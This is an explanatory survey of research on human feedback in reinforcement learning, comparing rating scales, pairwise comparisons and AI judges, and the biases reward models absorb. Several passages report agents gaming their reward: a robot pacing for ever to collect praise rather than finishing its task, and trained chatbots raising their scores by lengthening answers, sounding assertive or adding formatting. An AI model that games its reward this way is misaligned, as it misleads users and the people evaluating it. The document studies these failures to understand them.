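At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, while at $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts fully however late it comes.

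Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk down a short corridor and through a door. The trainer gives +1 for a step towards the door, −0.5 for a step back, and +5 for going through it, which ends the task. The robot is standing in front of the door. If it goes through, it collects 5 points. If it steps back and forward again, it loses half a point and gains one, so each round trip earns half a point, and it can repeat this for ever. The discounted value of pacing is

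$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

| Discount factor | Value of pacing for ever | Value of going through the door | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 5 | Goes through |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 5 | Goes through |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 5 | Goes through |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 5 | Paces |
| 1 | Unlimited | 5 | Paces |

The trainer punished every step back and gave the largest reward for the right action. The loop yields a net positive reward only because the praise was stronger than the punishment. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 25 for going through the door would solve the problem, but at $\gamma = 1$ no finite reward would be enough.

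Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, and their 2014 article shows that it occurs with real trainers. They modelled the scores given by each of the 19 mountain-car trainers, then trained new agents to maximise the predicted scores under different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at $\gamma = 1$, and 18 did at $\gamma = 0.99$. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more predicted praise and did worse at the task.

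Those people had been training agents that maximized only the next score, and might have scored differently if the agent had also counted later scores. In a second experiment, 42 online participants each trained an agent in a small maze with one of five discount factors. Success again fell as the factor rose, and 86.6% of trainers created at least one loop with a positive total score. But trainers did adapt to the agent, since every trainer gave more reward than punishment at $\gamma = 0$, whereas most gave more punishment at 0.99 and above. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. The positive skew therefore depends partly on how the agent reacts, which makes it hard to remove by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

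Heavy discounting prevents the loops, and earlier researchers had mostly used it without giving this reason. The kitchen game had a discount factor of 0.75. But heavy discounting also makes the agent short-sighted, so the trainer must guide it at every step instead of rewarding only the goal and letting the agent find a route.

Knox and Stone also found that it helps to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal and keep adding up its points. In the corridor, going through the door and starting again would then earn 6 points every two moves, far more than pacing. In the maze, agents trained this way generally succeeded at every discount factor below 1. The benefit was smaller for agents that mainly updated their estimates for nearby places, as agents in larger tasks often must. Knox and Stone attribute this, too, to the positive skew.

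### Scores that depend on what the trainer expects

In 2009, Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they did not test this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) tested a closely related idea with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

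The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, the bad dog crossed the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour, starting with the same first step. People who had been training the bad dog gave that step an average of +9.8, while those with the alright dog gave it −18.3 and those with the good dog gave it −10.8.

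The scores varied widely within each group, and the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but the first group clearly differed from both. Participants tended to praise a step when it was an improvement and punish the same step otherwise. Since each participant saw only one kind of dog and knew its label in advance, the experiment shows that expectations change scores, but it doesn't show how one trainer's standards change as an agent learns.

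MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), that treats a score as a statement about whether an action was better or worse than usual. The technical name for this quantity is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as usual, and $V(s)$ is what it can expect if it behaves as usual throughout. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route. Praise for an action also fades as the agent learns it, even if the trainer's goals stay the same, because an action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero.

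The formula explains why the sign of the scores changed between the bad and the good dog. It fits the alright dog less well. That dog was behaving exactly as usual, so its advantage was zero, but people gave it clearly negative scores, perhaps because it had not improved.

COACH needs no model of the trainer. After a score $f$, it changes the parameters $\theta$ of the agent's policy by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

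which makes the last action more probable if the score was positive and less probable if it was negative. TAMER can do the opposite. Suppose that a trainer has rewarded a robot heavily for standing still, so that TAMER predicts a score of 4 for standing still and 3 for moving forward. The robot stands still and the trainer gives it a mild +1. This is lower than predicted, so TAMER lowers its estimate, say to 2.5, and the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real wheeled robot, which abandoned the correct behaviour after a single weak reward.

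One of the researchers also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones. The researcher knew how the algorithms worked, so the comparison does not show how either would perform with ordinary users.

COACH also tolerates some generosity. If a trainer adds the same amount to the score for every action in a given situation, the average direction of the updates stays the same. Praise for a wrong action, or a reward meant as a hint, does change that direction. Even when the scores have a clear meaning, COACH can behave sub-optimally. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found this for three kinds of score, including advantages, and proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

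### Two buttons or eleven

A finer scale lets trainers express more, but they must use many numbers consistently. The same choice arises when annotators rate chatbot answers from one to seven or users click a thumbs-up, though they judge whole answers rather than single movements. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared coarse and fine scales for a robot arm learning to press a button. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of the arm. Half judged each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first, but the workers were not told this.

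| Scale | What counts as agreement | Agreement with own earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within two points | 77.7% |

Someone choosing numbers at random would come within two points of their own earlier score only about 40% of the time, whereas someone choosing between good and bad at random would repeat their choice 50% of the time. The two-point allowance therefore does not make the finer scores look much less noisy than they were.

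Some of the inconsistency was drift. Between the two halves, 74 of the 90 workers changed their average score by more than 5% of the scale, and 48 of them became more generous. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 workers using numbers and 15 of the 45 using two buttons. Drift is a systematic error within a session because it raises or lowers many scores together. Workers also used the scale differently from one another, and these differences were larger with numbers. The workers scored recorded clips, so they were not reacting to a robot that was learning from their scores.

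Yu and colleagues then trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's scores and ran it on the real robot. Agents trained on the raw scores, centred by subtracting five, did slightly worse than those trained on good-or-bad labels. The researchers' own filter, STEADY, sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group that are as far apart as possible, then weights each score by its position in its group. A 6 from someone who usually gives 8 or 9 can then count as criticism. Agents trained on the filtered scores earned 4.2 points more on average than those trained on good-or-bad labels, on a scale from −50 to 14.

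Two simpler conversions, counting every score above five as good or every score above the person's recent average as good, did no better than the good-or-bad labels. The extra detail was useful only after careful rescaling. The evidence comes from one easy task, and the team tested STEADY on the data that had motivated its design.

Another option is to score whole attempts and turn the scores into comparisons. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked for a score from 0 to 10 for each full attempt and compared every attempt with the others. Three hundred scores give 44,850 pairs. Close scores may be in the wrong order, so the method gives a weaker preference when the gap is small. A one-point lead counts as a 94% preference and a five-point lead as 99%.

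In simulation, this helped on both tasks when the researchers added moderate noise to the scores, but on only one when they added more. The noise was random, so the test provides little evidence about drift. If a trainer becomes more generous during a session, later attempts will score higher than earlier ones that were just as good. The interface for human users addressed this by showing four earlier attempts with their scores and letting people revise them. With it, a handful of people trained a simulated arm to press a button, giving about 300 scores each.

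*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that having too few or too many rating levels can hurt learning, and that people found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one of two robot movements. The robot learned better from the slider than from a plain choice between the two, although users found the choice slightly easier.

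### Consistent scores that teach different things

Even a trainer whose scoring never drifts has to decide how to score a partly right attempt. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, in which 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. Players look for three cards, among twelve on the table, that are all alike or all different in each of four features: number, shape, colour and shading. The robot made a fixed series of wrong selections before finding each solution, and did not learn during the session.

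Nearly everyone gave correct selections full marks, but people scored incorrect ones differently. Nine people gave credit only for how many of the three cards belonged to the solution, seven only for how many features followed the rules, and 20 for both. Each person was fairly consistent. On average, a simple formula based on those two counts explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores.

The researchers then used each person's formula to score millions of simulated selections and trained a separate model on each set of scores. On 1,000 new boards, with eight cards instead of twelve, the models found the solution 62.9% of the time on average, but the worst model succeeded on 3.2% of the boards and the best on all of them. Random error cannot explain this gap, because the simulated scores contained none of people's remaining inconsistency. Models based on the formulas of people who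 knew machine learning well, or who had played Set before, did not do significantly better, but each group had only 12 or 13 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

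## Rating and comparing the same chatbot answers

When annotators score a robot, their standards drift, and they disagree about what a number means. Chatbot developers can avoid numbers by asking annotators to compare answers. If people have a settled opinion of each answer, their ratings and comparisons should put the answers in the same order. Several teams have tested this by collecting both for the same answers.

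In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used about 5,200 instructions, ranging from everyday questions to language exercises. Alpaca-7B, a small model built on Meta's LLaMA, wrote five short answers to each. In the rating format, an annotator saw one answer and scored it from 1 to 7, considering its accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. In the comparison format, an annotator saw two answers to the same instruction and either picked one or called them equal, an option marked "Use Sparingly" on the form. The researchers then inferred a comparison from each pair of ratings, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two answers rated 5 tied. They counted how often this result matched the annotators' direct comparison of the same two answers.

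Thirteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated 1,000 answers, and 13 other workers compared the same answers in 500 pairs. Four workers judged each item, and the study's main analysis pooled three of the four judgments. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, also judged 42,000 pairs in both formats.

The two formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58.0% for the AI judge. (The paper's introduction prints these two figures the wrong way round.)

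### What the 59% consists of

The human results break down as follows, as shares of the 500 pairs.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer wins | Comparison: second answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs. On another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. They picked opposite winners on 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the 41.5% for which both gave a winner.

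A tie in one format only weakly contradicts a winner in the other, since a seven-point scale leaves little room to show a slight preference when about 80% of answers score above 4, as they did here. Bansal and colleagues discarded tied comparisons before training a reward model, so a tie loses information, while a reversal teaches the model the opposite order. The two formats would have taught a reward model opposite orders on about 14% of pairs, which is a much smaller problem than the headline figure suggests.

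However, the remaining agreement is low. Unrelated ratings and comparisons with the same overall shares of ties and winners would have matched on 33% of pairs, and the actual figure was only about eight points higher. When both formats gave a winner, they agreed 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Different people did the two tasks, so it is not clear how much of this comes from the format. The researchers tested how well one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie, and the score was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1%, so one group's ratings matched another group's comparisons about as well as a single person's comparisons matched other people's. This check slightly understates the effect of the format, because the 63.1% pools three people on both sides, which removes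 some random error and should have raised the score. The change of format may have added some disagreement, but ordinary differences between people could explain most of the 59%.

The pairs on which the two formats disagreed were also closer in quality. Where both formats gave a winner, the ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points if the formats agreed and 1.28 if they did not. Bansal and colleagues suspect that when two answers are close, people rely on a single criterion, such as accuracy, and that the format influences which one. Random error could also explain this, and people are less consistent on close pairs even within a single format. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students compared answers to 50 questions, with different students seeing each pair in opposite orders. Their inconsistency score was 0.145 when the answers clearly differed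 in quality and 0.332 when they were similar.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a hybrid format, in which annotators scored both answers from 1 to 7 while viewing them side by side. These scores disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, almost exactly as often as the comparisons did. The researchers conclude that seeing a second answer changes what annotators pay attention to. That may be right, but in this test, as in the main one, nobody repeated the separate ratings to see how often they would change from one round to the next.

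### AI judges

Differences between people cannot explain the 58% for the AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, because the same model gave both sets of labels. But only 8.9% of its pairs were reversals. The instructions for comparisons did not offer it a tie. Instead, the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the model's choice changed. These ties made up 47.1% of its comparisons, so nearly half the time its choice depended on which answer came first. In a smaller test, GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts in the two formats on 50% of pairs.

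AI judges also give tied ratings, for the same reason people do. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges scoring one answer at a time give nearly everything a high mark. Answers that GPT-4 had preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, but two of the judges gave the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8.

Models from 2025 did better on easy pairs, where one answer was clearly better, but not on hard pairs, where the two were similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared the scores and choices of 13 models. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent across formats, and its scores and choices matched on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent when comparing answers, yet its scores and choices matched on only 32.5% of hard pairs. Checking a judge's consistency in one format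 therefore gives little assurance about the other.

### What annotators said they noticed

To find out why the verdicts conflicted, Bansal and colleagues asked people to explain their judgements on 50 instructions. One instruction gave strict rules for writing a fill-in-the-blank question around the word "peeling". Neither answer followed them. Two of the three people comparing the answers preferred the longer and more elaborate one, and one of them called the other answer "kind of boring in comparison". The raters, who saw one answer at a time, checked it against the rules and gave the elaborate answer a 2 and the plain one a 4.

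Another instruction included a passage about the video game series *Age of Empires* and a question about what the series is. One answer summarised the passage and the other copied it until it reached the length limit. All three people who compared the answers chose the copy because it had more detail. But the raters gave the copy a 4 and the summary a 5, and one complained that the copy added nothing to its source.

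In both examples, the people comparing answers favoured the denser one. The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* (ICLR 2024) describes the opposite pattern, in which raters favoured denser answers and people making comparisons favoured accuracy. A few hand-picked examples cannot show which pattern is more common. The explanations do suggest a difference in method, since raters mostly judged an answer against the instruction, while people making comparisons mostly judged it against the other answer.

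Length made no difference in this dataset. The chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and higher-rated answers were not longer. But Alpaca could write at most 128 tokens, so the dataset did not include the long, padded answers that might have attracted people in a comparison.

### Training and testing in the same format

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the feedback format affects the finished system. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-n selection. Annotators judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, counting a tie as half a win.

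When people compared answers, ordinary Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time. Selecting answers with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and selecting them with the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated each answer separately, training on comparisons no longer had an advantage, as the ratings-trained model improved on ordinary Alpaca by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3.

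With one worker judging each item, a lead of 5.9 points over 553 instructions is close to what chance could produce, so the human result alone is weak evidence. The researchers also ran several variations of the experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, and the result pointed in the same direction each time. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003.

| Variation | Test format | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
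|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller reward model of a different type | Comparisons | 43.9% | 47.3% |
| | Ratings | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| The same, with ratings converted into comparisons before training | Comparisons | 45% | 47.3% |
| | Ratings | 46% | 42.0% |
| Alpaca retrained on the selected answers | Comparisons | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| | Ratings | 44.0% | 43.0% |

The second variation is the most informative because both reward models learned from pairs with the same loss, so the difference must come from the labels and not from the mathematics of training. The gap shrank to about one point in the third variation, which is the closest to how developers change a model's behaviour in practice.

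None of these reward models was trained on human labels. The experiment shows that the models learn different things from GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings than from its comparisons, and that when people compare answers themselves, they favour what the models learned from comparisons. It does not show that human ratings and human comparisons would produce different chatbots. There is still a plausible risk that a developer who both trains and tests with comparisons will measure a larger improvement than users would report if asked about one answer at a time.

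### When the same people use both formats

Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for *HelpSteer2-Preference* and trained reward models on them. Each annotator saw two answers, rated both on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. Annotators couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences.

The two formats agreed well here, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference, where 1 would be perfect. Several features of the design favoured agreement. The same person gave both judgements within minutes, with both answers in view, and may have chosen a preference to match the ratings just given. The researchers had also removed outlying judgements. The result shows that people can keep the two formats consistent when they use them together, but it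 doesn't show whether they would give the same verdicts independently.

Even so, among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently favoured one answer 45.5% of the time. This kind of mismatch also made up most of Bansal and colleagues' 59%, and it suggests that annotators had a real but small preference in many of those ties.

The reward models performed almost equally well on RewardBench, where the one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. RewardBench consists of comparisons, so if training and testing in the same format were a strong advantage, the model trained on comparisons should have benefited. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons scored 93.7. The researchers take this as a sign that the two kinds of label contain different information, although the gain is small. In early experiments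 they also tried converting ratings into comparisons, but the results were disappointing, which they attribute to preferences that don't show up when two answers get equal ratings.

In the workshop paper *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, half of them about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each student rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same answers in pairs, in a new order. Two students judged each pair, so the results can show whether judgments differ more between the two formats or between students.

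| Study | What differs between the two verdicts | Same verdict | Tie in only one | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Format (same student) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Student (both rating) | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Student (both comparing) | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Format and people | 41% | 45% | 14% |

Students who switched formats contradicted their own earlier verdicts no more often than two students using the same format contradicted each other. This supports the suspicion that much of the disagreement in Bansal and colleagues' study came from using different people.

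Comparisons did not produce better data either, as measured by agreement between annotators. Two students comparing answers gave the same verdict slightly more often than two students rating them, but they also picked opposite winners more often because they called fewer ties. Chance-corrected agreement on which answer was better was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev report no evidence for the common belief that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous, but they did not train a reward model.

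They go further and suggest that the two formats may measure different things, for two reasons. First, a student's own verdicts in the two formats matched only moderately. But a student repeating a comparison would also change some answers, so to support the claim, the study would need students who did the same format twice. Second, the pairs on which students disagreed sharply were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of about a quarter. If some pairs were simply hard to judge, students should have disagreed about them in both formats. But with only two students per pair, a sharp disagreement is partly luck, and luck would also make the two sets of pairs differ.

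Collecting both formats did also help show whether students simply favoured whichever answer came first. They preferred the first answer in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%. However, the first answers also received top marks more often when students saw them alone, 23% of the time against 16%, so they were probably better. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Their ratings also favoured the second answer, but they gave those ratings with both answers on the screen, so the order could have influenced the ratings too.

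### Asking how much better

Some formats combine features of ratings and comparisons. The person compares two options and reports how strongly they prefer one over the other, which gives the learner a number.

The team behind *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* used a slider for this, with one robot movement at each end. They assume that a person with no random error would place the slider at

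$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta},$$

where $r(P)$ and $r(Q)$ are the rewards of the two movements and $\delta$ is the largest difference between any two movements the robot could show. If the result falls outside the range from −1 to 1, the slider stops at the end. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, says how large a difference has to be before the person pushes the slider all the way. Suppose $\delta$ is 10 and one movement is better by 3.5. Someone with $\alpha = 0.7$ puts the slider at 0.5, and someone with $\alpha = 1$ puts it at 0.35, although both feel the same difference. People use sliders differently, just as they use rating scales differently, so the robot has to estimate $\alpha$ along with the preferences.

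A slider position rules out many more possible preferences than a plain choice does, because it shows roughly how much better one movement is than the other. The researchers tested this in two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, using videos of a robot serving a drink. The movements varied in the drink, speed, arm height and how the robot dealt with a pan in its way. After ten questions in each format, the robot predicted people's answers to ten new questions significantly better if it had learned from the slider. But when people watched the movement the robot had judged best for them, they liked it about equally in either case. The new questions in the main analysis also used the slider, which may have favored the robot that had learned from it.

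For chatbots, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using the strength of a preference. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, $\sigma$ the Bradley–Terry function, and $m$ the stated strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The three losses are

$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

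If the chosen answer leads by two points and the annotator called it much better, the loss is 0.13 in the plain version, 1.31 in the margin version and 0.38 in the scaled version. The margin loss is high because a two-point lead is smaller than the required margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The scaled loss is three times the plain loss, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. The plain and margin versions both scored 91.5 on RewardBench and the scaled version scored 92.7, so using the strength of a preference improved the score only in the scaled version.

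People are more likely to repeat strong preferences than slight ones, which is one reason to give strong preferences more weight. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. These samples are too small to establish the size of the difference.

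Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that developers waste information about how strongly annotators prefer an answer. They note that Meta's Llama 3 team merged the top two of its four levels of preference and discarded the rest. They instead convert each label into a probability. "Slightly better" could stand for 75%, and they suggest telling annotators that it means three quarters of people would prefer that answer. In their experiments, a small Llama reward model scored 76.7% on RewardBench after training on plain choices, 80.2% when the labels included ties, and 81.0% with five levels.

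The researchers simulated these labels instead of collecting them from people. They treated an existing reward model's probability for each pair as the true one and drew labels from it at random. If the probability was 80%, a plain choice favoured the better answer 80% of the time, while a three-level label was a win 60% of the time and a tie 40%. Both average 0.8 if a tie counts as half a win, but the three-level labels vary less, so finer labels were bound to contain less random error. The method assumes that real annotators also give the same average on every scale, which studies of people using two formats call into question.

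*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) collected graded labels by asking people how much they would pay to get the answer they preferred. Annotators reported that this made each judgement take about 6% to 10% longer. Training on these amounts gave a mean squared error 56% smaller than training on plain choices. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic's students named prices for bets, they contradicted their own choices between those bets, so the amounts could contain a systematic error that plain choices do not.

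## Comparisons and the pull of longer, more confident answers

A preference for longer answers is the best studied of the biases that comparisons do not cancel out. Bansal and colleagues found no such preference among their short answers, but in all the other datasets described here, the preferred answers tend to be longer.

### A lean that grows in the reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Hired annotators made about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries for the training. The researchers expected length to matter, so they kept only posts whose posters had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. The trained models still learned to write longer summaries than the posters had.

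To find out how much this helped, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the annotators' choices:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = q_A - q_B + \lambda \log\frac{\text{length}(A)}{\text{length}(B)}.$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the strengths of the two writers, whether models or people, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra length helps. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and gives a length-controlled win rate. If $\lambda$ is 1.25, a model that wins 70% of its comparisons with summaries 20% longer than its opponent's would win 65% at equal length.

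After an adjustment for length, annotators still preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than before. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over one of the same size trained only on demonstrations, so most of the advantage had other causes.

The reward model favored longer summaries more than the annotators did. The table shows how often each picked the longer of two summaries by the same writer.

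| Summaries | Annotators | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, small model trained on demonstrations | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| Reddit posts, large model trained on demonstrations | 56.9% | 60.3% |
| Reddit posts, large model trained on comparisons | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| News articles, large model trained on demonstrations | 62.4% | 64.7% |

Only the gap in the second row is clearly larger than chance would produce, but there is similar evidence from another test, in which the reward model was worse than people at recognising improvements that shortened a summary. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve existing summaries, then had other annotators and the reward model choose between the old and new versions. When the improvement made the summary longer, people and the reward model both preferred the new version 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, people preferred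 the new version 76% of the time and the reward model 63% to 66% of the time (the paper gives two slightly different figures).

### How much of the reward is length

Training against a reward model can strengthen such a bias much further. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward a model gains in training comes from length alone. They trained small Llama models on three datasets. Only WebGPT, a set of answers to general questions, contains human comparisons. Stack infers preferences from upvotes on answers from the technical question site Stack Exchange, and RLCD consists of conversations in which an AI model wrote one good and one deliberately worse reply.

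The researchers grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Any gain within a bin must come from something other than length. The rest of the gain comes from answers moving into bins for longer answers, where rewards were already higher before training.

| Dataset | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | How often the labels favour the longer answer | Correlation between length and reward |
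|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, which left little to compare within each length bin. In a second run, the researchers tripled the penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. The Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, which probably explains why length contributed less there.

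WebGPT's labels favour longer answers the least, but its reward is the most strongly linked to length. The strength of the preference in the labels therefore can't fully explain the link, which also depends on how easily the reward model can learn anything else. On WebGPT, picking the longer answer matches the annotators' choice 55.7% of the time, and the full reward model matches it only 61.5% of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's predictions for each pair during training. For most pairs, it never became confident about either answer. When it did, it usually favoured the longer one, and nearly all of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the annotator had preferred the shorter answer.

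The summarising or answering model then learns the easiest way to raise its score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55.7% chance of the longer answer winning corresponds to a reward lead of 0.23. If the longer answer in a typical pair has 50 extra tokens, adding 130 tokens, as the WebGPT model did on average, would raise the reward by 0.6, enough for a predicted 64% win rate over the original. The model can lengthen any answer, even on a subject it handles poorly, whereas earning the same reward by correcting a mistake would require it to identify the mistake. The preference for longer answers decides only a few pairs in every hundred in the labels, but after training it can affect every answer.

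In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and rewarded nothing but length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer $y$ reaches a target length $L$. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the real reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%. A reward that contained no information about human preferences did about as well as one learned from thousands of them.

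Length alone did not make the judges prefer an answer. On WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens per answer. The longest of eight answers from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition, so the trained model had to add length by writing more descriptively. Some of the extra length may have been useful, which makes it harder to correct for. The judges were OpenAI models imitating human annotators, and people might have been less impressed.

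### Confidence passes for accuracy

People comparing answers can see which one is longer if they look, but a confident tone is harder to allow for because it affects whether they notice mistakes.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked online workers to rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Other workers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting the material in the request did.

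The workers also had trouble judging factual accuracy separately from other qualities. As a check, the researchers included some texts that answered a different request. Workers marked more factual errors in these texts, even though the texts were no less accurate than the others and the workers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers think people form a general impression first and then look for errors that fit it.

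In the main experiment, the researchers varied the tone by giving each model a hidden instruction to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, as if it did not know the subject. Workers judged 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Excluding refusals, workers missed many of the factual errors the researchers found, and missed more of them in assertive texts. Workers thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

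The researchers knew what they were testing, so their count is not a neutral standard. But a third group of workers rated assertiveness, and their ratings also correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68). That correlation could arise because confidence impresses people, because good answers sound more confident, or both.

Training a model on such judgements should push it towards confident-sounding answers, but the evidence that this happens is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. The closest comparison was with Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores without RLHF. The two models differ in size, data and developer, so the researchers call the finding preliminary.

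### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is another easy way to make an answer look better. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting features in public preference datasets. One contains nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. The preferred answers also had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's choices showed the same preferences, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which people's choices did not.

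The votes can't show that formatting caused the preference, since better chatbots may also write longer and more heavily formatted answers. The researchers tested this directly with AI judges, but nobody ran the test with people. They paired answers that had a certain feature with copies that differed only in having it removed. Given 200 such pairs for each feature, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8%, and the one with a list 75.8%, counting ties as half. An indifferent judge would score 50%.

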